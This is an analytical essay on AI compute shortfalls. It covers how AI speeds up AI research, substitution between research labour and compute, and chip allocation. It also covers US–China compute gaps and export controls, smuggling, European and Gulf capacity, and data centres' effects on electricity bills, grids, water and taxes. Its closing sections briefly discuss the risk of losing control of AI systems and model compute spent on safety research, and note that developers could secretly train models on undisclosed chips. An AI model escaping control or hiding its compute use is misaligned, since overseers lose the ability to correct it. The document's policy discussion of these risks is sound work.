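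Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the sum:

- Overall progress combines growth in training compute with better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
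- Research needs both labour and experimental compute. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing. After several months it might need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI gives them about a 12-fold gain. The match is close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra considers much higher or lower figures plausible.

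Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic is unlikely to have left its researchers so short of chips. Once AI made each researcher more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A 2.5-fold speed-up therefore takes 5.3 times the labour if experimental compute stays fixed, but only 2.5 times if that compute also rises 2.5-fold. Tadepalli estimates that, once this extra compute is counted, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If so, a compute shortfall would have prevented much of the speed-up.

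Both calculations assume a particular degree of substitution between labour and compute. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Near zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. Above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute indefinitely. Giving the two equal weight, the usual formula is

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

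The table shows how much research output rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 36 | no limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on staff, salaries and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how far the companies shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to researchers. Their basic estimate was about 2.6, which means labour can readily replace compute. When they instead measured compute by the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, the estimate dropped to around zero. Compute per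 researcher had risen enormously, but frontier experiments had also come to need more of it. Which estimate is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the data do not settle that.

Davidson thinks extra research labour can do much to make up for limited compute. An earlier Davidson essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), argued that abundant AI researchers could choose better experiments and run smaller ones, and that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. The evidence from Anthropic strengthens this case. Progress roughly doubled while compute grew at its old rate, although many economists hold a view that implies extra labour should have made little difference. Davidson concludes that this rules out strong bottlenecks, but that milder ones could still appear later.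 Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress does not keep accelerating.

Ege Erdil, a co-author of the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, set out the opposing view in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Erdil argues that staff and compute grew together throughout the history of deep learning, so past progress cannot show what staff would have achieved without more chips. Erdil also argues that compute can become the limit even if labour and compute are not strict complements. The third row of the table, where σ is 0.83, illustrates this: research output keeps rising for a long time as labour grows, but a hundredfold increase in labour raises it only sixfold.

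The evidence from Anthropic fits Davidson's argument better than a strong version of Erdil's. An elasticity of 0.5 would cap the gain at twofold, but Cotra's calculation requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. With a tenfold increase in labour, the gains in the other rows range only from 2.3 to 4.6 times, so those rows are hard to tell apart. They differ far more at a hundredfold increase, which no developer is known to have reached.

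Google DeepMind's experience suggests the opposite. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, as the compute model would predict. The lack of a speed-up may only mean that AI was doing less of the research there than at Anthropic. But in late November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

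An appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' paper can be used to estimate roughly what this dispute means for a shortfall. It adds research labour to the model and gives it twice the weight of experimental compute. When the labour was human and OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute would have slowed the horizon's growth by about 45 percent. If AI labour has doubled the pace of progress and the pace stays doubled, the same equation gives a slowdown of only about 20 percent.

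However, keeping up that pace would require research labour to grow about 45-fold every year, and AI systems doing research run on the same scarce chips. A shortfall would reduce both the number of these systems and the experiments they could run. Halving compute growth would therefore probably slow progress by more than a fifth, and the slowdown could be close to half.

### Moving chips from users to research

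A developer can protect its research from a shortfall by serving its users less. To keep research compute unchanged, it has to cut inference by

cut in inference = share of compute lost ÷ inference's share of compute

OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025. If it lost 30 percent of the total, it could protect research by cutting inference about 60 percent. Anthropic spends less than a third of its compute budget on inference, so it would have to cut inference by more than 90 percent to absorb the same loss.

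If a 60 percent cut reduced OpenAI's $40 billion of annualised revenue in proportion, the company would lose $24 billion a year. The actual loss would be smaller, because OpenAI could restrict free users first, send more questions to small models and drop products that use a lot of computing, as it did with Sora. But revenue helps pay for the next data centres, so a developer that turns away paying customers to protect this year's research may be able to afford less compute the year after.

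High demand can also move chips the other way, from experiments to serving customers, because customers bring in money immediately. Outsiders have had little way of knowing which use companies cut when chips are short. That may change, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes how the company allocates its compute.

Moving chips from other uses to research works well against a one-off loss of compute but poorly against slower growth, because a developer can do it only once. Raising research's share of compute from 50 to 80 percent gives researchers 1.6 times as much. If total compute had been tripling every year and then began taking two years to triple, research compute would fall below the originally planned level after about ten months, even with this shift.

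### What if spending stops growing?

Even if companies stopped raising their spending on chips, the stock of compute would keep growing for years. Each year's purchases add to the chips already running, and the same money buys more computing power each time. Suppose buyers add 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the world total to 53 million, and then spend the same amount every year. The table shows the total at the end of each year, in millions of H100-equivalents, with and without the usual 35 percent annual gain in performance per dollar.

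| End of year | Chips improve 35% a year | Growth | Chips do not improve | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | – | 53 | – |
| 2027 | 98 | 84% | 86 | 62% |
| 2028 | 158 | 62% | 119 | 38% |
| 2029 | 239 | 51% | 152 | 28% |
| 2030 | 349 | 46% | 185 | 22% |

These totals include retired chips. If chips last five years, those sold up to 2025 would be out of use by the end of 2030, which would remove about 20 million.

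If the stock instead kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 349 million by the end of 2028, two years earlier than with flat spending. Flat spending would therefore roughly halve the growth rate of compute over these four years. On the strict compute model, the horizon would then take twice as long to double. Compute growth would keep slowing after 2030, towards the 35 percent a year that comes from better chips alone.

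An individual developer's computing power could grow faster than the world total if it rented a larger share of that total, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing. Higher chip prices would slow that growth. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025, so a lasting rise in the cost of memory or advanced chips would lengthen the delays they forecast, even if OpenAI spent as much as it planned.

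## How would a shortfall change competition between countries?

Supporters of fast construction in the United States often argue that Chinese developers will overtake American ones if American data centres open late. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, says that keeping an edge in AI will require terawatts of power. One terawatt is ten times the AI capacity that Epoch AI and EPRI consider plausible worldwide in 2030, and running that much constantly would use about a quarter of the world's electricity.

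The argument assumes that delays in building data centres would shrink America's advantage in compute, that a country with less compute ends up with worse AI, and that a US shortfall would help a rival rather than an ally.

### Who has the compute?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. It relies mainly on customs records, which are informative because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them. Yam News, a Taiwanese outlet, reports that the US share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slow.

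The table compares these shares with SemiAnalysis' count of data-centre capacity for all kinds of computing at the end of 2026, from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

| | Data-centre capacity | Share of capacity | Share of AI compute since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56 GW | 50% | 72% |
| China | over 24 GW | 22% | about 10% |
| Everywhere else | about 31 GW | 28% | about 18% |

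China's share of data-centre capacity is twice its share of AI compute, which suggests that the country is short of advanced chips rather than buildings. The capacity figure is uncertain because published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

Both sets of shares measure where equipment is, not who controls it. Five American hyperscalers own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, some of it abroad, and Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

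### American chips and Chinese power

American developers can buy the best chips but often wait years for grid connections and permits. Chinese developers can get power and permits faster but have less access to the best chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead in energy and the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* (Tom's Hardware) reports that one Chinese campus delivered its first 120 megawatts within a year. The Nebius site in New Jersey, by contrast, fell far behind schedule.

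Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the uncertainty range. Other Chinese chipmakers add to China's total.

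Even that output depends on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half will use slower memory, and most of the rest need Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

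More memory would not solve the problem for long. US controls keep China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

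### What the Horinger site can show

Huawei publishes little about its data centres, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined its campus in Inner Mongolia from space. They worked in four steps:

- **Find the AI buildings.** One of the campus's three zones has few cooling units, so it probably does not hold AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling.
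- **Estimate the power.** The type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much heat the buildings can shed, and therefore how much IT power they can use. The total is 286 megawatts.
- **Check what is running.** Water vapour over a cooling tower and coloured ghost images of moving fans suggest that three of the four buildings are in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts these three at 170 megawatts.
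- **Infer the chips.** Huawei's sales, with a four-month lag for installation, imply about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, the largest site in the world by compute, with a range of 3 to 12 percent across that interval. Epoch AI also gave a higher figure for Colossus 2 in November, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would lower the central estimate to about 5 percent.

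Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7 percent of its compute, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. China therefore needs more than twice as much power for the same computing, so its advantage in electricity gives it less of an advantage in compute.

One site doesn't show how much compute a country has. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which is fair evidence that China's largest sites are small. But the country's compute may be spread over many smaller sites. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so largest sites Epoch AI tracks, three of them Chinese, account for only about 27 percent of the world's AI compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

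There may also be a much larger site. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) covers a report that Z.ai has finished a gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt would power about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026, so Z.ai would struggle to fill the site soon.

### Export controls in late 2026

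The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally avoid the restrictions by renting the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of that loophole. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American. The rule also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

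Smuggling weakens export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and three-quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

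Some of China's chip shortage comes from its own government's import restrictions. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale.

Americans disagree about whether to sell H200s to China. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that while supply is tight, each H200 exported deprives the United States of more computing power than China gains. The memory figures support this, since two H200s use about as much high-bandwidth memory as one B300 but provide the computing power of only 2 H100s, compared with 2.5 for the B300. The argument fails if factories have spare capacity, or if the memory used in H200s would not suit newer chips.

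### How far would late American sites close the gap?

At the end of 2025, the United States had roughly 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China had about 2 million, a ratio of about 7 to 1. If the world adds 33 million in 2026 and the United States gets 78 percent, the American stock will grow by about 26 million. The table shows the ratio at the end of 2026 if some of those American additions don't arrive, for three levels of Chinese supply. The last column uses a scenario from CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, in which the United States exports 3 million H200s to China in a year.

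| American additions in 2026 | China adds only Huawei's output | Plus the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | Huawei's output plus 3 million H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 14 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 30% lower | 11 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 50% lower | 9 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In the first two columns, America's advantage grows even if it adds only half the expected capacity. Selling China 3 million H200s would shrink the advantage more than losing half a year's growth in American capacity would. People who want to preserve the American lead in compute should therefore care more about chip exports than about construction delays.

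The first two columns probably understate Chinese supply, because they leave out smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese makers. If China got a tenth of the world's new compute, as it has on average since 2022, the ratio would be about 8 to 1 without an American shortfall and 6 to 1 with a 30 percent shortfall. A shortfall would then narrow the gap slowly. Even if America's stock of compute grew only 1.5-fold a year while China's doubled, China would need about seven years to catch up.

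### Has less compute meant worse models?

Compute seems to have given the United States a lead of months. In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best models overall. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute should be about 14 months behind. At that rate, a four-month lag corresponds to only a 1.7-fold difference in compute.

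One reason is that a country's total compute matters less to a developer than having enough for one large run. At 40 percent of peak speed, Horinger could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the run might take twice as long, but Horinger could still complete it. Followers can also adopt methods that others have already tested and train on the output of leading models, and until the November rule they could rent advanced chips abroad. Some, like DeepSeek, have used their chips unusually efficiently.

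Sceptics reply that benchmarks make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can train for the skills that public tests measure, and a model that matches a leader on short problems may fail on long, messy tasks. The estimate also compares only released models, so it leaves out any that the leading companies have built but not yet released. In January eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations of overtaking the United States.

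The same lag also matters more when progress is faster. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a model four months behind the leader could handle tasks about two-thirds as long. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks less than half as long.

The stronger reply is that anyone can copy an open-weight model, but running it for millions of people takes chips. Chinese companies do serve large audiences. ByteDance's Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. But ordinary chat needs little computing capacity, while the coding agents that earn American developers the most need a lot. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and free products explain some of that difference, so the chip shortage cannot explain all of it.

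Counting H100-equivalents somewhat exaggerates China's handicap in serving users, because generating answers depends mainly on memory bandwidth. By Epoch AI's figures, the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have a total bandwidth of about 3.9 million terabytes a second. Nvidia's would total about 47 million if they were all B300s. That would give Huawei about 8 percent of the bandwidth, which is twice its share of arithmetic capacity but still small.

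Chinese developers can partly avoid the problem by letting others run their models. An American or European cloud company can host Kimi or DeepSeek on Nvidia chips, and export controls do little to stop this. The models then spread without using Chinese capacity, but the cloud company collects most of the revenue.

The evidence so far suggests that a shortage of compute limits the quality of a country's best models less than it limits how much AI the country can use. That could change if AI systems come to do most AI research, because a country with more chips could then run more of them and extend its lead.

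### Where would the projects go?

If data-centre owners cannot get power in the United States, they can look abroad. The biggest plan is in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is building a campus with several American companies. Epoch AI lists the first phase as 1 gigawatt and the whole campus as 5 gigawatts, planned for 2030. With 5 gigawatts of facility power, the campus could run enough GB200 chips to match the computing power of 4 to 5 million H100s, at least twice China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

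Other regions could not quickly absorb a large American shortfall. If 30 percent of the 50 gigawatts scheduled in the United States for 2026 and 2027 had to move, those 15 gigawatts would equal all the data-centre capacity in Asia outside China, and slightly exceed that of Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. Those regions also have queues for grid connections and shortages of transformers. Gulf sites carry a further risk. After war broke out with Iran, Epoch AI judged in April that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably would not derail the expansion.

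An American company can still control the compute if a site moves abroad, because it can own the chips, train its models there and sell the results anywhere. The November rule encourages this in South-East Asia by exempting American customers from the new licence requirement. But the United States loses physical control of the site. A foreign government can cut the power, change the law or fail to protect the site, and a model's parameters may be easier to steal.

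A place that hosts data centres gets construction work, tax revenue and better infrastructure, but few permanent jobs. Guizhou, a poor province in south-western China, has attracted them with its cool climate and renewable power. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) reports that residents have seen better jobs and infrastructure, but that researchers consider the economic benefits limited and local debt is high.

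Hosting data centres also gives a country less influence than politicians may expect. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between activity on a country's territory and activity by companies headquartered there, and point out that neither by itself gives the government control. A host can tax or regulate an American-owned data centre, but the owner decides who uses its chips, and the US government decides whether the data centre can buy more.

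### What can Britain and the EU secure?

Britain and the European Union have both tried to build their own capacity. In January 2025 the British government set a target of expanding public AI compute at least twentyfold by 2030, and it has created "AI Growth Zones" where it promises faster planning decisions and grid connections. Britain's largest public machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. Twenty such machines would provide about 109,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than Horinger has now but about a tenth of Colossus 2.

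The EU's plans are larger. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were GB200s, the five sites together would have the computing power of about 1.3 million H100s, less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Their IT equipment would draw about a gigawatt and the sites would cost roughly $48 billion at the prices used in the break-even example. The Commission planned to raise €20 billion, which would cover about half.

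Neither programme would support a frontier developer for long, but countries can benefit from much less capacity than a frontier developer needs. Public machines let academics test ideas at a scale they could not otherwise afford. A government can keep health records or defence work on computers under its own laws. It can also keep enough chips to run an open-weight model in case a foreign supplier cuts off access. Going by Epoch AI's estimates for the newest racks, about 280 of them, using 42 megawatts of IT power, could serve a million people at once with 25,000-token prompts. If real racks managed only a fifth of that output, the same service would need 210 megawatts. At $46 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $10 billion, which Britain or the EU could afford.

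A long wait for power costs developers much more than expensive electricity, a common complaint about British sites. Faster grid connections are therefore probably the most useful thing the Growth Zones offer.

A country with its own data centres still depends on others for the chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip sales to more than half of the EU's members, including Poland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but in November 2026 it added licence requirements for Singapore, a close partner. A country that loses access to new chips can keep using the ones it has, but they become outdated within a few years.

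Europe may get more leverage from selling chipmaking equipment than from hosting data centres. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the number of these machines to estimate the maximum number of AI chips the world could make by 2031. Liu and Turobov find that national AI strategies tend to name visible end products, such as large language models, and overlook the materials, design and equipment behind them. But using ASML as leverage would be risky, because the company depends on American parts and Europe depends on American cloud companies.

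## Would the public be better off with slower expansion?

A data centre can make money for its owner and still leave other people worse off. Neighbours live with the noise, electricity customers may have to pay for new power plants and lines, and everyone shares the risks of more capable AI. The public also gains tax revenue, jobs and AI services, so slower expansion would leave it better off only if the harms fell by more than the benefits.

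### Electricity bills

The clearest evidence of higher bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have their plants available in a future year, and all the successful plants in an area receive the same price. Extra demand therefore raises the price of all the capacity, including the capacity households need. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40 percent of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres due to open in 2027 and 2028. The auction cost $16.4 billion, so the data centres' share was about $6.5 billion, or nearly $100 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay part of that.

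Household bills in parts of New Jersey, which is in PJM's area, had already risen 20 percent by the 2025 governor's election. Data centres caused only some of that rise, because bills also cover fuel and local power lines.

New demand can also lower prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity use grew fastest tended to have smaller price increases. Those states could spread the fixed cost of their grids over more sales. The PJM result differs because PJM is short of power plants. Its demand forecast for 2028–29 rose by about 2 gigawatts, but its July 2026 auction attracted only about 0.5 gigawatts of new supply.

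Crosier and colleagues model how this could develop in Texas. The wholesale price P, in dollars per megawatt-hour, settles where demand equals supply:

I × 1.75 × (1 − P/70) + X × 1.56 × (1 − P/150)² = supply

At today's price of about $30, ordinary customers would use I and data centres would use X. Ordinary demand starts at 55 gigawatts and grows 3 percent a year, while data-centre demand starts at 8 gigawatts and grows by 6 gigawatts a year. The table below shows the solution for the sixth year, and its last two columns compare each group's consumption with what it would use at $30.

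| New supply each year | Price per MWh | Ordinary customers | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | –51% | –31% |
| 3 GW | $42 | –31% | –19% |
| 6 GW | $35 | –11% | –7% |
| 9 GW | $27 | +7% | +5% |

Ordinary customers cut back more because data centres in the model respond less to price. The model probably exaggerates the cuts, since most households would pay more rather than stop using electricity at a wholesale price of $70. Still, the table shows that the effect on bills depends on whether power plants keep up with data centres, so building data centres more slowly or power plants faster can protect customers.

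### Who pays for the grid?

A utility recovers the cost of lines and substations through charges that regulators approve. Suppose a utility's grid costs $1 billion a year and serves customers with a combined peak demand of 5 gigawatts, and a developer wants to connect a 1-gigawatt data centre. The table shows what the other customers would pay under different rules and yearly costs for the necessary upgrades.

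| Other customers pay, $ million a year | Upgrades cost $150 million | Upgrades cost $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| No data centre | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone shares all costs by peak demand | 958 | 1,167 |
| Data centre pays only for its upgrades | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Costs are shared, but the data centre never opens | 1,150 | 1,400 |
| The same, but it must pay 85% of its share anyway | 987 | 1,202 |

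Utilities usually share costs among their customers, so other customers gain from a data centre that is cheap to connect and lose from one that is expensive. They lose most if the utility builds for a data centre that never arrives. To prevent this, the utility AEP Ohio has since July 2025 required new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request, for up to 12 years. Connection requests then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many applicants had not been serious.

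These rules cover the cost of wires, but a data centre can still raise the price of generation for everyone, as in PJM's auctions, unless it also brings new supply.

### Strain on regional grids

Data centres cluster where power, land and network links are good, so national averages don't show the strain on some grids. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) projected where six large American technology companies would use electricity in 2030. They used language models to gather information about the companies' plans from corporate reports, policy documents and news, then applied low, middle and high rates of expansion. They divided each region's data-centre demand by its generating capacity to get a "Power Stress Index". They consider that a region with an index above 0.25 may need dedicated transmission lines or extra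 supply at peak times.

The figure is near 0.5 for Ireland, above 0.25 for Oregon, between 0.20 and 0.30 for Virginia, Nebraska and Washington State, and below 0.10 for Texas, Japan and Australia. Fewer than ten regions account for nearly two-thirds of the projected demand.

The Irish figure looks high. Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's statistics office. That measure differs from the index, but a value near 0.5 would require consumption to more than double in six years. The Irish grid operator had largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin. The index also compares demand with local generation, so it is a poor guide to places such as Virginia that import a lot of power. It is more useful for ranking regions than for predicting blackouts.

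There is limited evidence that data centres have harmed the grid's reliability. Data centres in Virginia suddenly disconnected from the grid in 2024, but this did not cause a blackout. However, Crosier and colleagues cite a warning from the head of Exelon, a large utility company, that regions short of capacity could face rolling blackouts as soon as 2027.

### Emissions, water and neighbours

The Berkeley laboratory estimated in its 2024 report that generating electricity for US data centres emitted about 61 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023, a little over 1 percent of the country's energy emissions. If consumption reaches the laboratory's central forecast of 649 TWh in 2030 and emissions per kilowatt-hour stay at their 2023 level, the total will be about 225 million tonnes. Cleaner power would lower that figure, and more on-site gas turbines could raise it.

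The same report estimated that data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water, less than half a day of the US public water supply. Power plants consumed about 12 times as much to generate the data centres' electricity. The local effect can be much larger. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. But Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, found in 2024 that most of the state's data centres each used no more water than a large office building. Cooling systems that save water usually need more electricity, so local limits on water can add to the strain on the grid.

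Noise and air pollution affect the fewest people but can seriously harm them. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines at Colossus 1 before the county approved permits for 15 of them in July 2025. Slower national growth would do little for people living beside a site like this. They would benefit more from rules on where companies can build and what equipment they can run.

### Taxes, jobs and AI services

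JLARC also measured the local benefits. Building a typical Virginia data centre takes 12 to 18 months and employs about 1,500 people at its peak, but running it takes only about 50. Data centres provided up to 31 percent of local government revenue in the five Virginia localities where the industry is established.

Local governments collect most of this money, while states often give up sales tax to attract the projects. Virginia's exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 financial year. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion for the Texas exemption. States are becoming less generous. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 11 percent of recent data-centre bills offered new or larger incentives, down from 32 percent in an earlier set.

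The value of AI services is larger but harder to measure. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated that it was worth $97 billion more to Americans in 2024 than they paid for it. The effect on output has been smaller than many expected. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) quotes the Bank of England's estimate that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. In an economy the size of Britain's, that is roughly £3 to £6 billion of extra output for each year of growth.

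If expansion slowed, the public would keep these benefits, because existing data centres would keep running, but would lose the additional services that new sites would have provided. If prices rose, most users would give up their least valuable uses first. The loss would be far greater if the next generation of models brought major scientific advances. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Even a short delay could be fatal for people who are already ill.

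### More time to make AI safe

Amodei nevertheless wants developers to slow down, arguing in the essay that AI's abilities have advanced so fast since the summer of 2026 that work on preventing harm cannot keep up. The harms include losing control of AI systems and the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

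A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. If a catastrophe would destroy T years' worth of AI's benefits, a delay of d years is worthwhile when

fall in the probability of catastrophe > d ÷ T

If a catastrophe would destroy a century of benefits, a one-year delay would have to lower the probability of that catastrophe by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. Someone who expects the catastrophe to be human extinction would count many more years of lost benefits, and so would accept the delay for a much smaller fall in risk. The calculation gives benefits to future people the same weight as benefits to people alive now, which many people would dispute.

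Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain development from progress in safety methods and the ability to assess risk. Delay helps mainly if researchers use the time to improve those methods and assessments. They need chips for much of that work, so a chip shortage could slow safety research as well.

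*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a more optimistic assumption, without delaying any new capability. The best rule that also slows capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. These results depend on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be, but on this evidence, how developers divide their compute could matter more than how much they have.

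Supporters of limits on building also point out that a government can see a gigawatt data centre from space and inspect it, whereas it cannot easily tell what researchers have discovered. But outsiders can see only that a site is running, and most of the world's AI compute is in smaller sites. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies report how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the reports. Without such checks, a developer could secretly train a model on chips meant for customers.

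### A delayed training run and a limit on capacity

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower development but still opposes stopping it. The passage on the delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

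The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay has little effect because Anthropic did not stop its other research. It can use its chips to run experiments and improve existing models until January, and what its researchers learn will make the delayed run better.

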